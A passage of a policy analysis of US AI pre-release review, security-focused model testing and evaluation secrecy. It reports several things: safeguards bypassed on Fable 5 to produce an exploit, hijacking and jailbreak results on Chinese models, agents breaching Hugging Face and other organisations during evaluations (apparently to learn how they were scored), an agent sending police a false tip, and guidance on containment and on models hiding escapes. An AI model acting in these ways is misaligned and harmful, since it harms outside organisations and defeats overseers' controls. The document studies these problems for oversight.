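The Congressional Research Service points out that the scheme will miss models if developers stay out, if the threshold is too narrow or if 30 days is too short to find the danger. Small developers in particular may have to decide whether to join a scheme whose rules they have not read. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), open-source developers were largely absent from the preview of the framework. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit, told Reuters that it was still unclear how the administration would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer safeguards.

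### Why Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. The two models share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter. The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans,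 but the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest explanation of the government's directive. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government issued its directive after learning of these findings.

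Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but other researchers with the Amazon report could check it. If the result is right, the suspension removed little danger, because an attacker could have used another model.

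There is still a reasonable case for a brief pause. Behind its safeguards, Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic said could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Officials who had just learned of one hole in the safeguards couldn't immediately know how much it exposed. That could justify a few days of investigation, but it is harder to see why the investigation had to keep the model offline for more than two weeks.

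Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, quoted by Fortune (2026), refers to "Covered Models", which is a different term from the order's "covered frontier model". He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding requests more often.

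Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. If that account is accurate, Commerce's own testers thought well of the safeguards that had prompted the department to act. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since strong safeguards can still have holes, but the department has not publicly explained how it weighed them.

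The suspension came from Commerce's use of its power over exports, not from the order's review procedure, which agencies were still designing. A law-firm briefing on Mondaq calls this the first known use of that power against a particular frontier model.

### How voluntary the review is

Section 3(c) protects developers less than it seems to, because section 5 leaves every department's existing legal powers intact. Section 5 also says the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A company facing export controls could challenge them under other laws, but the promise of a voluntary scheme would not be enough to win.

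Lutnick's letter of 30 June makes the scheme look even less voluntary for Anthropic. The company agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Thomas and colleagues quote Lutnick as reserving the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Anthropic could still decline to submit its next model, but it would risk the department restricting the ones already on sale.

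OpenAI had a milder experience with GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked it to release the model only to a small group of partners at first, according to Raj (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6*. OpenAI agreed, and told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to TRT Haber's *Beyaz Saray, OpenAI'dan GPT-5.6 modelinin dağıtımını sınırlandırmasını istedi*. That gives officials more control than the joint choice in Trump's order. Altman accepted the testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. The request came two weeks after Commerce had acted against Anthropic, so OpenAI had recently seen what the government could do without a company's consent.

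Companies may also have ordinary business reasons to cooperate. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers writing soon after the order, warned that companies that stay out could be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts, federal cybersecurity help or selection as trusted partners. Their prediction is not evidence that officials have punished anyone. Better evidence would come from how officials treated a leading developer that refused the review and released a covered model anyway. Because participation is confidential, the public might never learn of such a case.

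Compliance with the order is voluntary, but the largest American developers have good reason to treat a request almost as an instruction. A small company with no government business and a model well below the threshold has much more freedom to decline.

### What 30 days costs

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a capability index. From February 2024 to June 2026, first place on that index changed hands 17 times, and the median leader held it for 49 days. A 30-day wait is therefore about 60% as long as a typical lead, and the 18-day suspension of Fable 5 was about 37% as long. The suspension came without warning, after customers had begun using the model.

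Whether a developer loses that much depends on what its rivals do. Suppose one company finishes a model 49 days before a competitor finishes a better one. If both wait 30 days, the first company still leads for 49 days, but its lead starts a month later. If the competitor skips the review, the lead shrinks to 19 days. A developer therefore loses the most when it takes part in the scheme and others don't, which gives each company a reason to avoid it.

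The extra delay will often be less than 30 days, because government testing can overlap with a company's own final checks. It could also be longer, since the 30 days don't include the time the NSA's director takes to decide whether a model is covered, or the period when only trusted partners can use it. A company whose lead would have been shorter than the median, say three weeks, could lose it before its partners received the model.

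A mandatory review would remove the advantage of opting out, at least for developers subject to American law. In November 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill that would require NSA reviews of covered models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* gives the time limit as 30 days, extendable by another 30. The full 60 days would be longer than a typical lead on Epoch's index. But the bill would let a developer release its model if the government missed the deadline, a protection the voluntary order doesn't offer.

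## What a national security mission tests and what it leaves out

The classified benchmark in Executive Order 14409 measures only hacking ability. A model could help someone grow a dangerous virus or defraud pensioners and still fall below the threshold. Other parts of the US government test for some of those dangers, but they also work from a list of security threats, which shapes what they test.

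Officials first name the threats, which for CAISI include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, and testers build tasks to match. The agency then hires people with the skills those tasks require. Planting flaws in a practice network, for example, takes a security engineer, not a child psychologist or an employment lawyer. The staff notice the kinds of problems they were trained to find. A security engineer reading the record of an agent that sorts job applications would spot a stolen password at once, but could easily miss that the agent ranked women lower, because that shows up only when somebody compares hundreds of rankings.

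### How the missions narrowed in 2025

UK AISI began with a wider brief. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reports that Rishi Sunak's government asked the institute to study how AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in transport and emergency services, and that the institute invited grant applications on those subjects. On 14 February 2025 the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

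The same announcement quotes Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said it had focused on security from the start. Bias may well have been a small part of the work, but the grant programme shows that it was included. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, as saying he was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut the work on bias. He couldn't tell whether anyone else would take it on.

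Kyle widened the mission in other directions. He set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, including fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute also kept looking at the possibility of losing control of AI, though Meyer thought it had stopped. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves", and UK AISI has since published research on sandbagging and cheating.

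In the United States, the change came through new instructions to outside researchers. *AI Bias Is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) reports that NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of scientists working with the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, and told them to give priority to "reducing ideological bias". The previous agreement had encouraged them to look for bias and discrimination in model outputs. Changing the expected skills can directly change who takes part, and therefore which problems the group is able to notice.

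A chatbot that leans towards one party has an ideological bias, which is a different problem from discrimination, such as a lending model rejecting equally good applicants from one ethnic group. In July 2025 Trump signed an order that bars federal agencies from buying chatbots with a partisan slant, and the order counts diversity, equity and inclusion as an example, according to WBHM's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies*. The government therefore remained interested in bias, but in the ideological kind rather than discrimination.

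It is hard to say how much fairness research the United States lost. Alongside the institute, NIST had founded a consortium of companies, universities and other groups, which grew to about 280 members. FedScoop found that NIST had shared no public record of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. The National (2026) reported that NIST renamed the consortium in May 2026 and refocused it on "AI innovation and adoption", with six task groups on measurement and evaluation.

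### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI's mission is easiest to see in its tests of Chinese models, because it has published detailed results. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs it to do this work. The first large report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, came out that September. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the cyber and software engineering tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

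The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email, to turn the agent against its user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American frontier models. With a common jailbreak, that model also answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

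Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the report as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, replied that the report contained no evidence of backdoors or spying code in the models. That is a fair answer to the panic he describes online, but NIST never claimed in its summary to have found a backdoor. The hijacking results are a good reason to be cautious about building an agent on those models, but they don't show that downloading the models is dangerous.

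CAISI measured political slant again in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. The model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI therefore has a workable way to test for bias in a model's answers, but its reports on Chinese models include no test of whether any model, Chinese or American, treats people differently by race or sex.

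CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, has drawn the most technical criticism. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). CAISI used a method from school examinations that assigns each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then rescales them so that every 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than 12 times as high.

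Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object that three of the nine benchmarks explain the large difference in scores. CAISI gives equal weight to each of five subjects, and two of them (cyber and abstract reasoning) had only one benchmark each. If those weights apply to the nine benchmarks alone, the three disputed ones make up half the total weight. For the cyber benchmark, CAISI ran only some of the tasks on DeepSeek and estimated the rest. On Epoch AI's index, which combines a different set of benchmarks, the gap between open and closed models is three to seven months.

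Brand and Lambert also think CAISI's test setup was too simple, because it left out the coding tools that companies train their models to use. CAISI also allowed only one million tokens per cyber task, weighted by token type, while UK AISI found that models could solve some cyber tasks only with 10 million or more. Both choices probably lowered every model's score, but it is unclear which models were affected most.

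CAISI has a good reply to part of this. It chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and two of the three disputed ones are not public, so a developer would have trouble training a model to pass them. On benchmarks that DeepSeek picked, V4 looked only about two months behind. CAISI also reported that V4 cost less to run than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, which it would be unlikely to publish if it aimed only to flatter American companies. A lag of between three and eight months is a safer reading than the single figure of eight.

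CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is broader. The model's cyber ability matched that of Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it, so not all Chinese models share the weakness CAISI found in DeepSeek's. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved writing working attack code with no stated malicious purpose. Its safeguards seem to respond more to a request's wording than to the task requested.

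In biology, GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but CAISI scored "compliance and detail, not accuracy". A wrong answer can therefore score as well as a useful one, so the test can't show uplift. The comparison is also uneven, because the American models had their companies' outside filters switched on, while CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. That setup is right for assessing what an attacker could do with a downloaded copy, but CAISI acknowledges that the results may not describe Z.ai's own service.

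By July 2026 the testing had become narrower. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested a later Moonshot model, Kimi K3, only for its hacking ability. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones", UK AISI's practice network, in one of ten attempts. It was also tested on 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, and never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. The overall cyber estimate rests on that one set of flaws, and UK AISI and CAISI warn that it is less certain than those for other models. The tests did not cover whether Kimi K3 was suitable for teenagers, so they could not help a family decide whether to let a teenager use it.

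### Coverage by type of harm

The table below compares the text of the executive order with the missions, guidance and published work of CAISI and UK AISI. "Unknown" means these documents don't give a definite answer.

The European column covers what developers must do and does not cover tests by the EU AI Office. The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. The code also gives examples of other risks to consider, including those to privacy, equal treatment, children and public mental health.

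| Harm | Executive Order 14409 | CAISI | UK AISI | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Classified benchmark | Published tests | Published tests | Assessment required |
| Biological and chemical weapons | None | Published test of biology refusals; chemistry results unknown | Tests since its early work | Assessment required |
| Nuclear weapons | None | Work through the TRAINS Taskforce; results unknown | Unknown | Assessment required |
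| Foreign models | No specific provision | Published tests | Published tests | Same duties for every signatory |
| Agents acting outside instructions | None | Guidance in October 2026; test results unknown | Published tests | Assessment required, as loss of control |
| Persuasion | None | Tests for Chinese government narratives; otherwise unknown | Published study | Assessment required, as harmful manipulation |
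| Fraud | Prosecution, if it involves hacking | Tests of hijacked agents that send phishing emails; otherwise unknown | Research team; results unknown | Developer's judgement |
| Discrimination | None | Fairness dropped from research agreements in 2025 | Outside its focus since 2025 | Example to consider |
| Privacy | None | An aim at its founding; current tests unknown | Unknown | Example to consider |
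| Harm to children and mental health | None | Unknown | Research on sexual abuse images; mental health unknown | Example to consider |
| Reliability in public services | None | Review of monitoring methods; test results unknown | Unknown | Developer's judgement |

The lower half of the table is emptier than the upper half, and several of its entries describe something other than a test. On fraud, for example, Section 4 of the order, in the Federal Register text, directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, or to commit another crime during a break-in. Someone who clones a woman's voice and phones her mother for money hasn't broken into a computer, so the order doesn't prioritise the case, although ordinary fraud law still applies. The order also gives no one a reason to test how well models can carry out this kind of fraud.

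CAISI has so far collected questions about reliability. It held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed the literature on monitoring AI systems once people are using them, and NIST (2026) published the resulting list of gaps and open problems. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor says that testers who check only whether an agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake it made along the way. He says there is still no standard process for testing such an agent's safety in the real world.

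The European column is the fullest, but the code covers only risks large enough to count as systemic under the AI Act. A chatbot that gives wrong advice in one town's housing office would probably never qualify, however much harm it did there.

### When the agent is the intruder

Security testers usually picture a human attacker who uses a model as a tool, but two disclosures in July 2026 involved models that breached outside organisations while being tested. In one case, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. In its August report, METR judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to work out how the evaluation was scored. The other disclosure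 came from Anthropic, whose models had breached three real organisations during evaluations that staff had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency. UK AISI had a similar problem in its own tests on the live internet.

A tester with a narrow cyber mission could notice these incidents, since breaking into a company's computers is hacking whoever does it. But the order's benchmark would have given little warning, because it measures what a model can do when told to attack, and nobody had told these agents to attack those companies. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in how likely they are to attack without being told to. The damage in these incidents was also of a kind that security agencies look for, but the Associated Press describes another agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing, which no test of hacking ability would predict.

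In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA responded by publishing ten voluntary practices for developers who train or test agents on long tasks with little supervision. According to the National Law Review, the document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. It defines near-misses separately. The AI system is the source of the harm in a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target in an ordinary cyber incident. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders and misuse of physical machinery, as well as hacking.

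An agent's action counts as a control incident only if it was "uninstructed". If an outsider hijacks an agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so the hijackings that CAISI tests for are not in themselves control incidents. The Hugging Face break-in fits the definition well. Incidents in evaluations that staff set up wrongly are harder to classify. An agent told to attack that mistakes a real company for part of the exercise has arguably followed its instructions. But the agencies' examples of control incidents include exploiting a weakness caused by human error, so they probably mean to include at least some of these cases.

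Most of the practices concern containment. The agencies advise developers to give agents as little access as possible, assume that agents will often find and exploit gaps, and monitor them with tools they can't reach. After an incident, developers should pause similar agents and check that the repaired controls would have caught the original behaviour, for instance by replaying it. One practice concerns training. If a developer penalises a model for an escape that a monitor caught, the model may learn to hide the next one, so the agencies advise recovery methods that don't make bad behaviour harder to detect.

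The guidance also calls for developers to report incidents and near-misses voluntarily to CAISI and the NSA. ExecutiveGov reports that CAISI drew on its experience testing frontier models, and that a consortium group specialising in agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment commented on the draft. The group's involvement is a small example of how a mission can widen again when people with new expertise join.

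The definition still leaves out an agent that follows its operator's instructions but carries them out badly. If a welfare office tells an agent to reject doubtful claims and it rejects thousands of honest ones, no controls have failed, so the agencies would have no control incident to report. Yet the claimants would be much worse off than the victims of many hacks.

### Persuasion without an attacker

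*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from UK AISI and the University of Oxford, found that the AI systems tested were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donations strengthen the finding because giving money is better evidence of persuasion than saying one has changed one's mind. However, the effect in an election campaign could be much smaller, because voters have not agreed to take part, as people in an experiment have, and can leave the conversation.

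A tester limited to hacking and weapons would have had no reason to run this study. The US government was moving away from the subject. In 2025 the White House planned to remove references to misinformation from federal AI guidelines, according to WBHM. UK AISI was able to publish the study more than a year after its supposed narrowing because its mission is broadly worded. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* page describes the aim as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". Kyle had also spoken of protecting democratic values, which allows persuasion to count as a security issue.

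The British case shows that a security mission can cover a broad range of risks, but officials decide how broad. They can justify studying persuasion by pointing to foreign propaganda. They would find it harder to justify studying a companion chatbot that makes lonely teenagers lonelier, because no hostile state or criminal is involved.

### The case for a narrow mission

Supporters of a narrow mission can argue that it lets CAISI focus its budget of $10 million a year. Each new subject would need its own tasks, experts and methods, so covering every harm in the table would probably produce many tests but no strong ones. There is also a good case for putting weapons and hacking first, because the harm could be very large and hard to reverse.

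The argument about legitimacy is more difficult. Almost everyone agrees that a model shouldn't help make nerve gas, but people disagree about what counts as fair. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, said the institute's work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". A government tester that did decide such things could be used to press companies to change what their models say. Trump's order on "ideological agendas" suggests this danger is real, and a future government could apply the same pressure in the opposite direction.

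The argument is stronger against judging a model than against measuring it. NIST could report the demographic gaps in its facial recognition tests without saying what gap would be acceptable. A tester could do the same with a model that ranks job applications, by changing only the name on each one and publishing how the rankings changed. The argument is much stronger for political opinions, because there is often no right answer to compare with.

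The remaining defence is that other bodies cover the omitted harms. In his letter, Kyle cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce bias, and his department's work on AI assurance. Both may be useful, but he described neither as a programme for testing frontier models. Britain also has regulators with legal powers. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces the Equality Act. They usually act after something has gone wrong, and often against the organisation that used a model rather than the company that built it.

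In the United States, government oversight of AI models is weaker for discrimination than for harm to children. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they check companion chatbots for harm to young users. That gives officials information, although the companies still do the checking. By contrast, Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules on disparate impact, where a practice looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage. Testing a model for discrimination mostly produces evidence of disparate impact. Some states have their own audit laws, which apply only within their borders.

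Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration treats model safety as a security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy, and that this overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He points out that Jay Clayton, who leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force, is the Director of National Intelligence, and that Emil Michael, who was also appointed to it, is the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Toh's criticism is strongest on secrecy, which has no obvious purpose in a test for unfair hiring. It is weaker as a complaint about CAISI's choice of tests, because a small agency can't test for everything.

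Whether an omission matters depends partly on where the harm arises. Discrimination in hiring depends on which model an employer uses, what it asks the model to do and who applies, so a regulator with access to the employer's records can learn more than a testing laboratory with early access to the model. Persuasion and harm to mental health, by contrast, can come from the model's ordinary conversations with millions of people, and a test before release could catch them early. Security testers have the access to run such a test but little reason to, and the consumer regulators who do have a reason usually see the model only after its release.

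## How evaluation results become secret and how they can be released

Consumer regulators could learn a good deal from reading security testers' results, even without access to unreleased models. In the United States, several laws and orders can keep those results from them. The strictest protect national security information in general and nuclear weapons information in particular, while less strict ones cover sensitive unclassified material. Officials can also choose not to publish results, and they need no legal ground for this until someone requests the document.

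### Who can make a score secret

Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (White House, 2009), sets the general rules for classifying and declassifying information. These rules still applied in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification across the government, cited the order as its authority for a new notice (ISOO, 2026).

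An official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have "original classification authority", which belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads and people they name in writing. The government must own, produce or control the information. The information must fall into one of eight categories, which include weapons systems, intelligence methods and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems that matter to national security. The official must also be able to describe the damage that disclosure could do. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could cause "damage", Secret if it could cause "serious damage", and Top Secret if it could cause "exceptionally grave damage". An official who seriously doubts the need to classify something is supposed to leave it unclassified.

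Suppose the NSA runs its classified cyber benchmark on a hypothetical Model X, which solves 74 of 100 tasks, above a hypothetical threshold of 70 for a covered frontier model. Because the NSA produced the score and it describes a capability that matters to national security, an authorised official can classify it as Secret if they decide that disclosure could do serious damage. The official must mark the score with the reason for classifying it and a date or event that will end the secrecy. A CAISI analyst who copies the score into a memo needs no classification authority but must copy the marking too.

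The developer may still publish its own results. If it writes its own tasks, runs them on its own computers and also gets 74, the government neither produced nor controls that number. The public could then see the company's score for Model X but not the government's check on it.

The order also lets officials classify a compilation of individually harmless facts if together they reveal a new connection that itself qualifies for protection. For example, suppose officials announced that Model X was covered and Model Y was not. If X had scored 62 on a public cyber test and Y had scored 58, a reader could guess that the secret threshold corresponds to about 60 on that test. This risk is a fair reason for caution about releasing lists of covered models, but the rule is easy to abuse because almost any two test reports together reveal something that neither reveals alone.

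The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to avoid embarrassment, or to restrain competition. If the NSA had set up the test wrongly and Model X should have scored 90, officials could not classify the correction just to hide the mistake. But the score was already Secret for a lawful reason, which would also cover the correction. The ban depends on officials' motive, which outsiders can hardly prove without seeing the document. People with authorised access can challenge a classification inside the government, and agencies must protect them from retaliation.

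Nuclear weapons information falls under a different law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which creates a category called Restricted Data. This category covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons and the production of their explosive material. The government treats such information as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person produced it and no official has looked at it. If Model X gave an NNSA tester a correct and unpublished detail of a bomb's design, the reply would immediately be Restricted Data. The percentage of questions that Model X answered correctly would probably not be Restricted Data, because it doesn't describe a weapon, but an official might classify it under the general rules.

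The White House's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010) created a third category, for sensitive material that is neither classified nor covered by the Atomic Energy Act. In a report on Model X, this could include the developer's trade secrets. Readers don't need a security clearance, but agencies limit who gets the material. Agencies may not refuse a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) because of the label alone. FOIA gives anyone a right to federal records unless one of nine exemptions applies.

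### Reasons for secrecy

The most obvious reason to keep parts of an evaluation secret is that they would help an attacker. A full record of Model X breaking into a network might contain working code for an unpatched flaw. In biology, a tester's questions can be nearly as sensitive as the answers, because a good question identifies a step that would-be attackers find hard.

Foreign governments can also use the results. An intelligence service with a table of what Model X can and can't do would know which parts of an operation to give to the model and which to leave to people. It could also see which company's model was most worth stealing.

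Test questions can also leak into training data. Developers collect text from the internet on a huge scale, so a model may learn the answers to a published test without anyone intending it. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a benchmark's 100 tasks without having seen the answers, but has memorised the solutions to 30 of them. It will solve those 30 and about 28 of the other 70, for a score of 58. The testers would overestimate its ability by 18 points and couldn't detect the error from the score alone.

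All of these are good reasons to protect tasks, answers and records of attacks. They are weaker reasons to hide a total.

### What secrecy costs

Keeping a result secret prevents outsiders from correcting it. Brand and Lambert could dispute CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro because CAISI had published its benchmarks, weights and token limits. Nobody outside the government could do the same for Model X. Its score of 74 is above the threshold of 70, but it comes from only 100 tasks. If the tasks are typical of the skill they test, a model with a true success rate of 68% would score 74 or more about 12% of the time. A critic who saw the score and the threshold would ask the NSA to run more tasks before calling the model covered.

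Secrecy also keeps results from people who could use them. A developer whose staff lack clearances might hear only that Model X is covered, without learning whether the model invented a new attack or repeated an old one, and so not know which safeguards to strengthen. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026), Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote that sharing findings openly benefits later researchers and "nurtures the entire research ecosystem". He also noted that Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

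The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how quickly openness can help. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report about six weeks after the attack. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, published their own account, reconstructed from about 1,300 records of agents at work. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which began a lawsuit over the secrecy of the government's review, points out that the independent evaluators studying this failure can't tell whether the review tests for it. They may be repeating the government's work or leaving a gap they assume the government has filled.

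Members of Congress may see classified information, but many of their staff can't, and members can't use it in a public debate. In 2026 Congress had trouble getting even unclassified details. The companies that report software flaws to GOLD EAGLE, the Treasury-led clearinghouse, depend on legal protections that were due to expire on 30 September unless Congress extended them. A senior official admitted that without an extension "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Protect Democracy objects that legislators had to decide on the extension without knowing the clearinghouse's terms or its legal basis. California legislators were likewise considering their own AI standards without having seen the federal framework.

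The public gets no warning from a secret result. Trusted partners can prepare for a model like X because they have access to it. A small hospital or the volunteer maintainer of a software library will learn of the model's capabilities only after its release, possibly from an attacker.

### How the US government stopped publishing

The American testing programme became more secretive over the summer of 2026, mostly without any announced decision to classify anything. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The web page about the agreements was gone by the afternoon of 11 May, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link first showed an error message and later led to CAISI's general website. The deletion hid little, since news outlets had already reported the agreements.

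A more important step came in June, when National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put Trump's order into effect. This account comes from unnamed people quoted in a Wall Street Journal article, which the Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They also said that the White House had ordered the May deletion and that CAISI was still testing models internally. Some officials saw the halt as part of a struggle over who would control testing.

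CAISI's job is unclassified testing, so the halt on publication affected work that the government had not treated as secret. In at least one exception, CAISI and UK AISI published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. As a result, anyone could read about that model's hacking ability, but not about that of the American models that companies were sending CAISI before release. Senator Budd had asked on 26 June that CAISI be free to publish "to the extent possible", but the halt was still in force in November.

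In August the White House declined to publish its finished framework for reviewing models before release. Trump's order classifies the benchmark but has no provision for classifying the framework, and officials acknowledged it was unclassified. One told reporters that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it (Axios, quoted in the *Complaint*).

Speaking to the Daily Signal, a conservative news outlet, defenders of the decision cited national security and said that the document was still changing (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). National security may justify removing particular passages, but the claim that the document is still changing is a weak reason for secrecy, because agencies routinely publish drafts and revise published rules. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, accepted that officials might have good reasons to classify the benchmark,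 but told Mitchell there was "no good reason to hide how the program works".

A letter organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, asked the White House to release the framework and warned that secrecy would probably reduce public trust. The signatories came from both left and right, and included the Center for American Progress and Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for free markets and small government.

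### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes authoritarian government, sent FOIA requests to four agencies on 7 August. It asked for the framework, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the legal authority, but not the classified benchmark or threshold. Cairncross's office replied that it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources", according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026). No agency had produced a record by 1 September, when the group sued.

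The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. On 30 October the government sent Protect Democracy a letter and a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the exemption the government relies on, so that a judge can assess the refusal. The most detailed account is *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) from Bot Mutiny, a little-known news site that links to the documents on Protect Democracy's website.

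By that account, the government found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page. One record is a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. Another is a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security from 24 May, which the government offered as its record of the programme's legal authority. The other 28 records (46 pages) are letters and emails telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. No record in the index is described as GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation.

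The refusal to release the framework is the hardest to defend. The government invoked the national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified information, but an official had called the framework unclassified in August. The official may have been speaking loosely, only some passages may be classified, or officials may have classified the framework later. Executive Order 13526 allows classification even after a FOIA request, but only document by document and with a senior official personally involved. According to Bot Mutiny, the letter used the phrase "grave damage to national security", which doesn't match the wording of any of the order's three classification levels.

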